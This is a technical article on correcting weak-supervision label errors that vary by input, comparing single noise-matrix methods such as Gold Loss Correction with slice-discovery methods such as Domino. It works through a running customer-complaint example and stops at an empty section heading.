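# Finding and correcting the regions where a weak supervisor's labels fail

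## Weak labels, gold labels and errors that depend on the input

Weak supervision trains a machine-learning model when careful human labels are scarce. A cheap, imperfect source labels many inputs, and the model learns from those labels. The source may be a small model, a set of hand-written rules, a crowd of paid annotators, or a large language model that grades other models' output. Researchers call the source the weak supervisor, its labels weak labels, and the model that learns from them the student. The student is usually more capable than the supervisor. Most projects also have a gold set of a few hundred or a few thousand inputs whose labels there is good reason to trust, for instance because experts wrote them. The gold set is usually too small to train the student on, but it can show where the supervisor makes mistakes, and some methods use it to correct the weak labels on the much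 larger set of unchecked inputs.

Suppose a company wants a model that picks complaints out of its customer messages. A small language model labels 100,000 messages as "complaint" or "not a complaint", and staff carefully label another 1,000 to make a gold set. The small model catches "The kettle arrived broken, please refund me" but misses the sarcastic "Fantastic, a third broken kettle, you people are on a roll". This kind of failure is plausible. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, list poor performance on particular linguistic styles among the ways a language model's labels can be consistently wrong.

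### The noise matrix, and three kinds of error

The usual description of a supervisor's mistakes is a table called the noise matrix, T. Its entry T(i,j) is the probability that an input of true class i gets weak label j. If the small model catches three quarters of complaints and never raises a false alarm, the row for complaints reads 0.75 and 0.25, and the row for other messages reads 0 and 1. A global noise matrix applies one such table to every input. The more general object is T(x), a table that may change from input to input. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, write the link between true labels Y and weak labels Ỹ as

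$$P(\tilde{Y}=j \mid x) = \sum_{i} T_{ij}(x)\,P(Y=i \mid x)$$

The chance that an input gets weak label j is the sum, over all classes, of the chance that the input belongs to that class times the chance that the supervisor would then label it j. With K classes, a global matrix has K² numbers, while T(x) has K² functions of an input that may have thousands of dimensions.

The form of T depends on how the errors arise. Random flips affect every input with the same probability, so a single number describes them. Class-level confusions depend only on the true class, so one matrix describes them. Berthon and colleagues give the example of a dog picture, which annotators are more likely to call a cat than a boat. Input-dependent errors vary with features of the input, and only T(x) describes them in full. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026)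 gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which draws more wrong diagnoses than a sharp one. An intermediate model, which Diochnos (2026) lists as constant-partition noise in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, divides the inputs and their true labels into a fixed number of regions, each with its own error rate.

Random and systematic errors differ in whether they would recur if the supervisor labelled the same input again. A tired annotator who mislabels a message today may get it right tomorrow. The small model will miss the same sarcastic message every time, and will miss the next one like it. Class-level confusions fall somewhere in between, because the direction of the error is predictable but which members of the class are mislabelled is random. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) corrupted a dataset's labels ten times with each kind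 of noise and counted how often each item was mislabelled. Class-level noise spread errors evenly within a class, while noise made with a language model affected the same items repeatedly.

There is decent evidence that real label errors depend on the input. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, cite a statistical test by Chen and colleagues (2021) that rejected the class-level assumption on real-world datasets. Ren (2026), in *MIND*, argues that when the supervisor is a model, its labels carry its own biases, so it errs consistently on inputs with the same local features. Ren's test cases are 3D room scans labelled by three pretrained models, which got roughly 20, 35 and 40 per cent of the labels wrong. The worst of the three models confused objects on surfaces without texture.

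### Why equal accuracy can do unequal harm

A hypothetical set of 1,000 customer messages contains 300 plainly worded complaints, 100 sarcastic complaints and 600 messages that are not complaints. Three supervisors each label 900 of them correctly. Supervisor A flips 100 labels at random. Supervisor B misses a quarter of all complaints, whatever their style. Supervisor C misses nearly every sarcastic complaint and little else.

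| Supervisor | Plain complaints wrong (of 300) | Sarcastic complaints wrong (of 100) | Other messages wrong (of 600) | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: random flips | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| B: class-level confusion | 75 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| C: input-dependent error | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |

One student classifies every message correctly. Another does the same except that it labels all 100 sarcastic complaints "not a complaint". Ordinary training favours whichever student disagrees with fewer of the weak labels. The correct student disagrees with each supervisor on the 100 messages that supervisor mislabels. The other student disagrees with 180 of A's labels, 150 of B's and only 20 of C's. Training on A or B therefore favours the correct student, but training on C favours the worse one, and more messages labelled by C would only strengthen that preference.

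For random flips the good outcome is a theorem. If every label flips with probability η below one half, and a rule has true error R, the rule disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

$$\eta + (1-2\eta)\,R$$

because it disagrees either when the label is honest and the rule is wrong, or when the label has flipped and the rule is right. The expression rises with R, so in expectation the ranking of rules survives. With η at 0.1, the two students come out at 0.10 and 0.18, as the count for supervisor A shows. Random error costs data instead. In the guarantee that Diochnos presents, the required number of labels grows in proportion to 1/(1−2η)², a factor of about 1.6 at 10 per cent noise and 25 at 40 per cent.

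No such theorem protects the student from supervisor C, because the errors form a majority inside one region. Diochnos works through an extreme case in which an attacker picks a region of the input space and flips slightly more than half the labels there. A learner that has to give the whole region one label then gets the whole region wrong. The same can happen without an attacker, so a supervisor that is wrong on 51 of 100 sarcastic complaints can produce a student that is wrong on all 100. Real networks don't strictly assign one label per region, so how closely they copy such errors has to be tested. Errors that depend on the input aren't always harmful. Im and Grigas point to a result by Menon and colleagues (2018) that the best possible classifier is the same for clean and noisy labels when the noise varies from input to input but affects both classes alike at each one.

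Which kind of error is worse also depends on how the labels are used. Fang and colleagues simulated a regression in which the labels served as a predictor. Adding a constant shift to every label left the estimated slope at 0.49, against a true value of 0.50, while random error lowered it to 0.29. When the labels are used to train a student, a constant shift is usually worse than random error, because random errors average out.

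Supervisors B and C have the same global noise matrix, with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 1). The matrix can't distinguish a supervisor whose mistakes a student can average away from one whose mistakes the student will copy. Telling them apart requires knowing which inputs the errors fall on.

### Embeddings, clusters and the error indicator

The gold set supplies that information for the inputs in it. Each gold input has an error indicator, which is 1 if the weak label differs from the gold label and 0 otherwise. The indicator averages to the supervisor's overall error rate, which is 0.10 for all three supervisors above. Predicting errors on the unchecked messages also requires a way to tell which of them resemble the gold inputs whose indicator is 1.

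Embeddings make it possible to group similar inputs. An embedding is the vector, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long, that a model uses to represent an input, and a good embedding model places similar inputs close together. A clustering algorithm then groups these vectors. The best-known one, k-means, starts with k provisional centres, assigns every input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A cluster is any group the algorithm produces, whatever its error rate, while a slice is a coherent subgroup in which the supervisor's error rate is well above its average.

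In the running example, the procedure would embed the gold messages and the weakly labelled pool with the same model, cluster them together, and average the error indicator over the gold messages in each cluster. If supervisor C labelled the messages and all 100 sarcastic complaints in the gold set fall into one cluster, that cluster has an error rate of 90 per cent, and the weak labels of the pool messages in it become suspect. If the embedding groups messages by vocabulary instead, the sarcastic complaints may share a cluster with 100 sincere thank-you notes that C labelled correctly. The error rate is then 45 per cent, and the cluster no longer separates the messages that need correction from those that do not.

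The indicator shows that two labels differ but not in which direction, so anyone estimating a matrix for a cluster needs the labels themselves. Errors in the gold set also affect it, and Fang and colleagues warn that even careful annotators make mistakes. Some disagreements come from messages that sensible people could read either way. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, estimate that share by giving two new human annotators the same instructions as the language model. How often these annotators disagree with the reference labels indicates how much of the model's error the task itself would cause in anyone. Without such a check, a cluster of ambiguous messages would look just like a cluster of supervisor failures.

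### Why weak labels alone cannot reveal T(x)

It would be cheaper to skip the gold set and work out the error pattern from the pool, which is a hundred times larger. In general this cannot work. Suppose supervisor C has labelled an unlimited number of messages in the sarcastic region and calls 10 per cent of them complaints. Write p for the share that really are complaints, m for the rate at which C misses complaints there, and f for its rate of false alarms. The equation for T(x) becomes

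$$0.10 = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

One explanation is that every message is a complaint and C misses 90 per cent of them (p = 1, m = 0.9). Another is that none is a complaint and C raises false alarms on 10 per cent (p = 0, f = 0.1). A third is that 10 per cent are complaints and C makes no mistakes. All three fit the weak labels perfectly, and more weak labels would only make the estimate of 0.10 more precise. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when, as in this case, different values of it predict the same data.

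*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that even a single global matrix of class-level error rates is non-identifiable without further structural assumptions. A common remedy is to assume anchor points, inputs that belong to a given class with certainty. The weak labels on an anchor point give one row of the matrix, so if the matrix is the same everywhere, a few anchor points per class determine it. If the matrix varies with the input, as T(x) does, they determine it only at those points. Im and Grigas prove that when error rates may vary freely with input and class, any method that uses only noisy labels must lose some accuracy in proportion to the amount of noise, even if anchor points exist.

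So researchers add assumptions about how T(x) varies. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume that inputs close together in feature space have similar matrices, and they penalise their model when neighbours' matrices differ. Their evidence, that people give similar-looking things the same label, concerns human annotators, but Ren's account of model biases supports the same assumption for a supervisor that is a model. Smoothness alone cannot determine which of the three explanations above is right, because each can hold uniformly across the whole sarcastic region. Ren addresses this by assuming that each error pattern has some region of feature space to itself, and that the correct label outweighs the wrong ones there. Under that condition the matrices are identifiable without any gold labels.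 But supervisor C breaks the condition on sarcastic complaints, because it rarely labels them correctly.

A few dozen gold labels from the sarcastic region would settle the question by showing that the messages are complaints. Nobody can collect that many around every input, so anyone correcting weak labels has to decide how widely to apply the evidence from each gold label, or where else to get evidence. There are five main positions on this.

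- One matrix suffices: estimate a single table from the entire gold set, as the method called Gold Loss Correction does, and every gold label helps to fix the same few numbers.
- Find the regions and correct each, using clusters or slice discovery (an automatic search for slices that nobody has named in advance), because the supervisor's errors concentrate there and one average hides them.
- Judge every label singly, by giving each weak label a trust score, an estimate of the probability that it is correct, which is what Berthon and colleagues' confidence scores express.
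- Use local agreement among several supervisors, since extra labels can stand in for gold ones: *InstanT* (2023) gives a theorem that three sufficiently informative noisy labels are enough to identify T(x).
- Leave the errors to the student, on the grounds that a capable student may not copy them and that, as Im and Grigas prove, plain training on noisy labels is already the best one can guarantee without further assumptions.

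## The case for one noise matrix for the whole dataset

The main argument for a global noise matrix is that a small gold set is enough to estimate it well. With two classes, the matrix has only two unknown numbers because each row adds up to one, and every gold label helps to estimate one of them. The gold set in the running example contains 400 complaints, of which supervisor B misses 25 per cent, so its estimated miss rate has a standard error of about 2 points. With a separate matrix for each of 20 clusters, each estimate would use only about 20 complaints and have a standard error of nearly 10 points, so much of the apparent difference between clusters would be due to chance.

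When the supervisor has labelled the gold inputs too, the estimate is a simple proportion, which *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) writes as

$$T(i,j) = \frac{\text{number of inputs with true class } i \text{ and weak label } j}{\text{number of inputs with true class } i}$$

Researchers still use a single noise matrix, including for labels that language models produce. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) applies one to the quality scores that a language model gives to training examples, and explicitly assumes that the matrix does not depend on an example's features.

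### Forward and backward correction

Knowing T makes it possible to train on wrong labels without copying them. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, set out two ways to do this. Forward correction changes the student's predictions during training. Write p(x) for the true class probabilities of input x and q(x) for the student's estimate of them. If one matrix holds everywhere, the weak labels at x follow the distribution Tᵀp(x), which is the equation from the previous section with T(x) replaced by T. Training therefore multiplies the student's output by Tᵀ before comparing it with the weak label ỹ, and the loss becomes

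$$-\log \sum_i T(i,\tilde{y})\,q_i(x)$$

With enough data and a flexible enough student, this loss is lowest when Tᵀq(x) equals Tᵀp(x). If T has an inverse, the only solution is q(x) = p(x), so the student learns the true probabilities from noisy labels. The multiplication by Tᵀ is needed only during training. T has no inverse when the supervisor treats two classes identically, because its labels then give no information about which of the two an input belongs to.

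Suppose a supervisor misses 60 per cent of complaints at random and never raises a false alarm. An uncorrected student learns that a complaint has a 40 per cent chance of being labelled "complaint", so it answers "not a complaint" every time. Forward correction multiplies the student's probability c that a message is a complaint by 0.4 to predict the probability that the weak label is "complaint". This prediction matches the labels on real complaints only when c is 1, so the corrected student learns to identify every complaint. The correction requires a single number, which a few hundred gold labels can estimate.

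Backward correction leaves the predictions alone and multiplies the losses by the inverse of T. For supervisor B, let a be the student's loss if the right answer is "complaint" and b its loss if the right answer is "not a complaint". A message with the weak label "complaint" then costs (4/3)a − (1/3)b, and a message with the weak label "not a complaint" costs b as usual. Since B labels three quarters of complaints correctly, the average cost of a real complaint is

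$$0.75\left(\tfrac{4}{3}a - \tfrac{1}{3}b\right) + 0.25\,b = a$$

which is the loss the student would have had with clean labels. Patrini and colleagues prove that this holds on average for any student and any invertible T. Their guarantee for forward correction is weaker, since it covers only the best student and not the loss of every student along the way. In practice forward correction usually did better. They suspect that the inverse matrix is to blame, because its entries can differ by orders of magnitude and make training harder.

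Their experiments show how much accuracy a correct matrix can recover. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they relabelled trucks as automobiles, deer as horses and so on with probability 0.6. A 32-layer network reached 53.6 per cent accuracy without correction, 74.3 with backward correction and 87.6 with forward correction, against 90.1 when trained on clean labels. On CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes, forward correction raised accuracy from 17.1 to 68.4 per cent, against 68.5 with clean labels. These are single runs, but the gains are too large to be due to chance.

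Those figures come from using the true matrix, which the experimenters knew because they had generated the label noise themselves. When they estimated T from the noisy labels alone, treating the inputs with the most confident predictions as anchor points, accuracy with forward correction fell to 77.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 15.9 on CIFAR-100, which is slightly worse than no correction. The quality of the matrix was now limiting accuracy, and a gold set is an obvious way to improve the estimate.

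### Gold Loss Correction

*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) introduced Gold Loss Correction, a three-step method that is the best known of those using one noise matrix for the whole dataset.

1. Train a network on the weakly labelled pool, so that for any input x it predicts the probability of each weak label, p̂(ỹ = j | x).
2. Run this network on the gold inputs. For each true class i, average its predictions over the set A_i of gold inputs in that class, and use the average as row i of the matrix:

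$$\hat{T}(i,j) = \frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{x \in A_i} \hat{p}(\tilde{y}=j \mid x)$$

3. Train a new student on everything. Apply forward correction with T̂ to the weakly labelled inputs and no correction to the gold inputs.

Unlike counting labels, averaging predictions works even when the supervisor never labelled the gold inputs. Each gold input also contributes a whole row of probabilities instead of a single count, which matters when there are many classes. A matrix for 100 classes has 9,900 unknown numbers, so counting 2,500 gold labels would leave most cells at zero.

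It is also important to average the network's probabilities rather than its top answers. A network trained on supervisor B's labels would give every complaint a 75 per cent chance of the label "complaint". Its top answer for each of them would be "complaint", so a table of top answers would wrongly suggest that the supervisor never misses one. Hendrycks and colleagues tested using top answers and found the estimates highly biased. On CIFAR-10, the average error was about twice that of Gold Loss Correction.

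The second step assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the input is known, the weak label gives no further information about the true label. The assumption would fail if, for example, an annotator had also heard the customer's phone call. It holds exactly when the supervisor is a model, because the model's label is based only on the input. Hendrycks and colleagues prove that it also holds whenever the input determines the true label.

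Conditional independence allows the error rate to vary from input to input. The second step estimates the average of T(x) over the inputs of each class, and that average exists however unevenly the errors are distributed. For supervisor C, the estimates would correctly be 0.75 and 0.25. Only the third step, which trains the student through T̂, makes the stronger assumption that this average applies to each individual input. Because that step leaves the gold inputs uncorrected, it relies on this assumption a little less, though Hendrycks and colleagues attribute most of the method's gains to the matrix.

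Gold Loss Correction works very well when the noise depends only on an example's true class. Tests of the method used labels corrupted at eleven strengths from 0 to 100 per cent and measured the area under the error curve, which is roughly the average test error across those strengths. Over several kinds of noise and sizes of gold set, Gold Loss Correction scored 6.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 42.6 without correction and 23.0 for forward correction with a matrix estimated without gold labels. On part-of-speech tagging of tweets, it scored 18.4 against 41.5 without correction. It also beat a method that uses the same gold set to learn a weight for each example.

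Another test suggests that a better estimate of the matrix would help little. On CIFAR-100 with flipped labels and a gold share of 5 per cent, about 25 images per class, replacing T̂ with the true matrix lowered the average error by only 0.96 points. Because one matrix described that noise completely, the test measures the error added by estimating T from few labels, but not the error added by using one matrix when the labelling errors vary within a class.

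### A weak classifier as the supervisor

The experiment closest to weak supervision used a weak model as the labeller. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on clean labels for only ten epochs (passes through the data), then used it to label the training images. Its labels were 40 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 and 7 per cent on CIFAR-100. A new network trained on these labels and a gold set had the following test errors, in per cent.

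| Dataset | Gold share of the data | Gold labels only | All labels, no correction | Distillation | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 62.9 | 28.3 | 60.4 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.6 | 27.1 | 28.1 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 31.3 | 25.9 | 17.8 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 82.4 | 71.1 | 88.3 | 68.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 67.3 | 66.0 | 62.5 | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 52.2 | 56.9 | 39.7 | 40.8 |

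Averaged over the three gold shares, Gold Loss Correction cut the error from 27.1 to 22.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 64.7 to 55.4 per cent on CIFAR-100. The matrix accounts for much of this reduction, since a variant that estimated its matrix without the gold images, but otherwise used them in the same way, had average errors of 26.4 and 63.7 per cent.

Distillation, which trains a network on the gold labels alone and mixes its predictions with the weak labels, was slightly better than the single-matrix correction at the largest gold share on each dataset and far worse at the smallest. This supports the argument that a matrix, having few parameters, can be estimated from fewer gold labels than a classifier needs for training. But the correction also gained little where gold labels were scarcest. With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 as gold, about 500 images, it reduced the error only from 28.3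 to 26.9 per cent.

The likely reason is that the uncorrected student was already doing well, classifying about 72 per cent of test images correctly even though 60 per cent of its training labels were wrong. A student can only be that much more accurate than its labels if the errors mostly average out, and Hendrycks and colleagues infer that the weak classifier's labels "have low bias".

### Real labels from online shops

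Clothing1M contains a million clothing photographs from online marketplaces, with unreliable labels, and 50,000 more labelled by hand. Its label errors arose naturally rather than being generated from a matrix. In the test by Patrini and colleagues, a matrix estimated from the hand-labelled images raised the accuracy of a network trained on the million weak labels from 68.94 per cent to 69.84 with forward correction and 69.13 with backward correction. A network trained only on the hand-labelled images reached 75.19 per cent.

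They then trained the forward-corrected network further on the gold images, which brought it to 80.38 per cent. For lack of time they did not do the same with the uncorrected network, so we don't know how much the matrix contributed to that figure. Hendrycks and colleagues later reached 80.67 per cent with Gold Loss Correction, against 79.03 for forward correction in the same procedure. Both networks used a matrix, so the 1.6-point gap shows that gold labels help to estimate one, but not how much using a matrix improves accuracy.

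On this evidence, the matrix adds about one point to a network trained on the million real weak labels, while gains on artificial class-level noise can reach tens of points. The difference may be partly because the shops' labels did less damage. Errors that vary within a class would also explain it, and we can't separate the two explanations using the Clothing1M figures.

### A supervisor that always gives its top answer

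In the CIFAR experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues drew each image's label at random from the weak classifier's predicted probabilities instead of using its best guess. They first raised the softmax temperature to 5, which divides the classifier's scores by five before turning them into probabilities, and so flattens the probabilities. If a classifier is 95 per cent sure of one of two classes, it gives that class only 64 per cent at temperature 5, and the sampled label is wrong more than a third of the time. Much of the noise therefore came from the random sampling, which makes it closer to the errors of supervisor A than to those of supervisor C.

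Most weak supervisors in practice don't behave like this. A rule gives the same complaint the same label every time, and someone who labels data with a language model usually records its top answer. For such a supervisor, every entry of T(x) is 0 or 1. The 0.25 in the global matrix is then the share of complaints that the supervisor will always get wrong, not the chance that any particular complaint gets the wrong label.

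Supervisor C has the same global matrix as B and labels 10 per cent of sarcastic complaints correctly. With forward correction, the student's output c for these complaints solves 0.75c = 0.10, which gives about 0.13. Without correction the output would be 0.10, so the student predicts "not a complaint" either way. C labels 97 per cent of plain complaints correctly, so they need almost no correction, but they get the same one. Solving 0.75c = 0.97 gives 1.29, and the output is capped at 1.

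That overcorrection causes errors on borderline messages but not on clear complaints. Suppose that four in ten messages in a plainly worded group are complaints, and C has labelled all of them correctly. The best single answer for the group is "not a complaint", which is wrong 40 per cent of the time. The global matrix raises the student's output from 0.40 to 0.53, so the answer flips and is wrong 60 per cent of the time. The correction therefore adds errors in a region where the labels were good, while barely helping in the region where they are bad.

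Defenders of the single matrix can reasonably reply that fixed errors do this kind of harm only if the student can learn where they are. If the complaints a supervisor misses are scattered too finely for any student to pick out, the student can't tell them from random misses, and the single matrix works as the theory predicts. So the disagreement is about how strongly real errors cluster and whether students learn the pattern.

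Direct evidence on this from language models is weaker than it seems. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the errors of language models with artificial noise on SemEval, a dataset about the relationships between words in a sentence. About half of the labels from Llama-3-70b were wrong. Its accuracy varied much more from class to class than under artificial noise, and three language models had similar patterns of confusion. The paper concludes that these errors depend on context, but its comparison uses class-by-class tables, which look identical for supervisors B and C. The finding shows that language models confuse related classes, which a global matrix can represent.

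*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested T-Revision and VolMinNet, two methods that estimate a single noise matrix from noisy labels alone, on slides of colorectal tissue. With 20 per cent of labels flipped at random, both reached about 96 per cent accuracy, against 94.4 for ordinary training. With 20 per cent input-dependent noise, both fell to about 91.5, against 93.3 for ordinary training. With 50 per cent input-dependent noise, T-Revision reached 74.1 and VolMinNet 77.2, against 76.6 for ordinary training.

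These differences are modest, and the ordinary network's results varied by a point or more between runs. Neither method had a gold set, so the benchmark does not test Gold Loss Correction. The input-dependent noise was also unusual. The image determined which wrong label it was likely to get, but Ma and colleagues drew its chance of a wrong label at random, so no region of images was much worse than another. The benchmark does show that a small advantage for the single matrix can become a small disadvantage when the noise no longer depends only on the class.

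### Guarantees for class-level estimation

Recent theory also strengthens the case for a single matrix by showing that its entries can be estimated reliably without gold labels if the noise is class-level. The older anchor-point approach requires predicting the weak-label probabilities correctly at a single input per class, which is hard when inputs have many dimensions. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) cites a worst-case error that shrinks as n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of labels, d the number of input dimensions and α a measure of how smoothly the probabilities vary. With d at 100 and α at 1, increasing n from 1 to 100,000 reduces that rate only from 1 to about 0.89, whereas a rate of 1/√n would fall to about 0.003.

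Their own method replaces the single point with a group of inputs. For each class j it trains a selector to accept inputs that very probably carry the weak label j, with a minimum share γ that the selector must accept. The frequencies of the weak labels among the accepted inputs then estimate how the supervisor treats class j. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of each estimated entry is at most

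$$C_T\,(R_\gamma + \varepsilon) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(K/\delta)}{m}}$$

where K is the number of classes and m the number of accepted inputs. R_γ is the smallest share of inputs from other classes that any selector would have to accept, and ε is the amount by which the trained selector falls short of the best one. The factor C_T is 2 divided by a margin, namely how much more often inputs of class j get the label j than inputs of any other class do. For supervisor B the margin is 0.75 for both classes, so C_T is about 2.7. With 10,000 accepted messages and δ at 0.05, the square-root term is below 0.03. Unlike the rate for anchor points, the bound does not grow with the number of input dimensions.

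In tests by de Juan and colleagues, the new estimators were usually more accurate than the anchor-point method, sometimes by a wide margin. On a dataset of letters with 20 per cent random noise, the average error per matrix entry fell from 0.044 to 0.005. The anchor-point method was more accurate in a few settings, such as on satellite data with 45 per cent flips when they used the stronger of their two classifiers.

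They also write, citing two earlier papers, that the class-level assumption has proved effective in practice even where noise may vary across inputs. All their own experiments use artificial class-level noise. Their theorem also assumes class-level noise, so it adds no evidence about input-dependent errors.

For supervisor C, the method would underestimate how often complaints are missed. The selector for complaints would accept the messages most reliably labelled "complaint", which are the plain ones. C misses about 3 per cent of those, so the estimated matrix would make C look nearly perfect on complaints, although it misses a quarter of them overall. A gold set drawn at random from the pool avoids this mistake because it contains sarcastic complaints in their true proportion, and so gives the right average.

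## The case for finding the regions where the supervisor fails

A single matrix applies the same correction to plain and sarcastic complaints, even when its entries are right on average. The alternative is to find where the errors fall before correcting them. When a supervisor keeps making the same mistake, the cause is usually some feature of the inputs, and inputs that share the feature should lie close together in a good embedding. A few gold labels can then expose a failure that covers thousands of inputs.

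If the pool of 100,000 messages has the same mix as the gold set, it contains about 10,000 sarcastic complaints, and C has mislabelled about 9,000 of them. Suppose a cluster contains ten gold messages and C got at least six of them wrong. If C's error rate in the cluster were its overall 10 per cent, that many errors would occur in about one such cluster in 7,000. If the rate were 90 per cent, they would occur in almost every such cluster. So ten gold labels can cast doubt on thousands of weak ones, provided the cluster does group the sarcastic complaints together.

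For the same reason, the gold set can be split into clusters without making every estimate too noisy to use. C misses 3 per cent of plain complaints and 90 per cent of sarcastic ones, so an error of 10 points in a cluster's miss rate would not hide the difference. An error that large would matter if the clusters differed by only 5 points.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) surveys examples, from medicine and elsewhere, of models that fail on particular kinds of cases. Models that look for collapsed lungs in X-rays have relied on the presence of a chest drain, a device that doctors insert during treatment, so they often miss the condition in patients who have no drain yet. Labellers can fail in the same way. The paper mentions labelling rules that work only on images from one type of scanner, and annotators who label street signs from a country other than their own.

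### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues also gave the search for such failures a formal statement. The search starts from a trained classifier h and a set of examples with true labels, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). The data contain some number of coherent groups, and h is less accurate inside each group than outside it by more than a chosen margin. The method has to return a set of slicing functions, each of which takes an input and its true label and gives 1 for members of a group and 0 for everything else:

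$$\psi^{(j)} : \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{Y} \to \{0,1\}$$

The search succeeds if, for every real slice S⁽ᵘ⁾, at least one of the returned functions satisfies

$$P\big(S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1\big) > \beta$$

Most of what the function selects must belong to the slice, but it can pass by selecting only a small part of the slice, such as 20 of the 10,000 sarcastic complaints. That is enough for an engineer who wants to know what is wrong with a model, but correcting the pool also requires finding the other 9,980.

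This definition doesn't require h to be a neural network. An audit of a labeller uses the weak label in place of the prediction h(x) and the gold set in place of the validation data. Any method that needs only embeddings, true labels and the labeller's answers can therefore audit a rule, a crowd or a language model accessed through a paid service. The difficulty is that the slicing functions take the true label as an input, and pool messages don't have one.

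### Mixture models that include the errors

Ordinary clustering does not use the errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that appending each example's loss to its embedding before clustering often fails, probably because one extra number has little effect among hundreds. Their method, Domino, builds the errors into the clustering model in three steps.

1. Embed every input with a model that places images and text in the same space. For photographs they used CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions.
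2. Fit a mixture model to the embeddings, the true labels and the predictions together.
3. Describe each slice in words.

The mixture model assumes that every example belongs to one of several components. Each component has its own normal distribution of embeddings z, its own distribution of true labels y and its own distribution of predictions ŷ. Within a component, the three are independent. Fitting means choosing the parameters that maximise

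$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The usual algorithm for this, expectation-maximisation, alternates between computing the probability that each example belongs to each component and re-estimating each component from the examples, weighted by those probabilities. The exponent γ controls how much the labels count relative to the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10, and suggest lowering it when slices look incoherent and raising it when they contain too few errors.

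Starting the components from k-means clusters produced slices that mixed false alarms with correct answers, so Domino starts each component from one cell of the confusion matrix, such as complaints that the model predicted were "not a complaint". It adds a little random noise so that components from the same cell can move apart. Domino then fits 25 components and returns those in which the true labels and the predictions differ most.

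Domino can therefore separate sarcastic complaints from sincere thank-you notes even when the embedding groups messages by vocabulary. The sarcastic complaints that the supervisor missed have the true label "complaint" and the weak label "not a complaint", while the thank-you notes have "not a complaint" for both. If complaints make up 99 per cent of one component and 1 per cent of the other, then with γ at 10 a true label of "complaint" favours the first by a factor of 99¹⁰, or about 10²⁰. The model would still separate the two groups even if their embeddings were almost identical.

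Domino describes a slice by averaging its embeddings, subtracting the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and searching a long list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues) demonstrates this on an image classifier that recognises cars. The classifier made 155 errors on 50,000 photographs, and the pattern was hard to see by scrolling through them. Domino returned slices of car interiors, vintage trucks and police vehicles, along with one whose images had nothing obvious in common. Several of the 155 errors seemed to be real cars that the reference labels had missed.

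Eyuboglu and colleagues tested how often Domino could recover slices they had planted. They built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, and made a classifier fail on a known group in one of three ways. They made a subclass rare in the training data, made the class correlate with an irrelevant attribute, or corrupted between 1 and 30 per cent of the labels in one subclass. A case counted only if the classifier's accuracy on the group fell by at least 10 points. Domino identified 36 per cent of the planted slices, and no earlier method identified more than 23 per cent.

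The main score for comparing methods is precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten highest-ranked examples that belong to the planted slice. The test uses whichever discovered slice fits best, a choice that requires already knowing the planted slice. On photographs with rare or mislabelled subclasses, Domino's mixture model scored 0.64, about twice the score of the next best algorithm. On slices that came from a correlation, dividing the examples by the cells of the confusion matrix worked better than the mixture model.

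In all 1,235 cases, the audit covered a trained classifier. Even where the training labels were corrupt, the audited classifier had learned from them, so it corresponds to the student, not the supervisor. A second set of cases comes closer to weak supervision. It used simulated predictors that were right 40 per cent of the time inside the slice and 75 or 80 per cent of the time outside it. Such a predictor is formally a weak supervisor with the constant-partition noise that Diochnos describes. In these cases, Domino's precision-at-10 was 0.57 on photographs and 0.77 on chest X-rays, the latter with embeddings from a model trained on X-rays and their reports. The experimenters had scattered the remaining errors at random, so the planted slice was the only pattern in the errors.

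Two related methods define regions differently. Spotlight, which inspired Domino, finds one region at a time by moving a round window through the embedding space to wherever the average loss is highest. A minimum size keeps the window from shrinking to a few high-loss examples. Because Spotlight uses only the loss, it cannot distinguish missed complaints from false alarms. PlaneSpot compresses the classifier's last-layer representation to two dimensions and clusters it together with the classifier's confidence.

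### Clustering errors by their training causes

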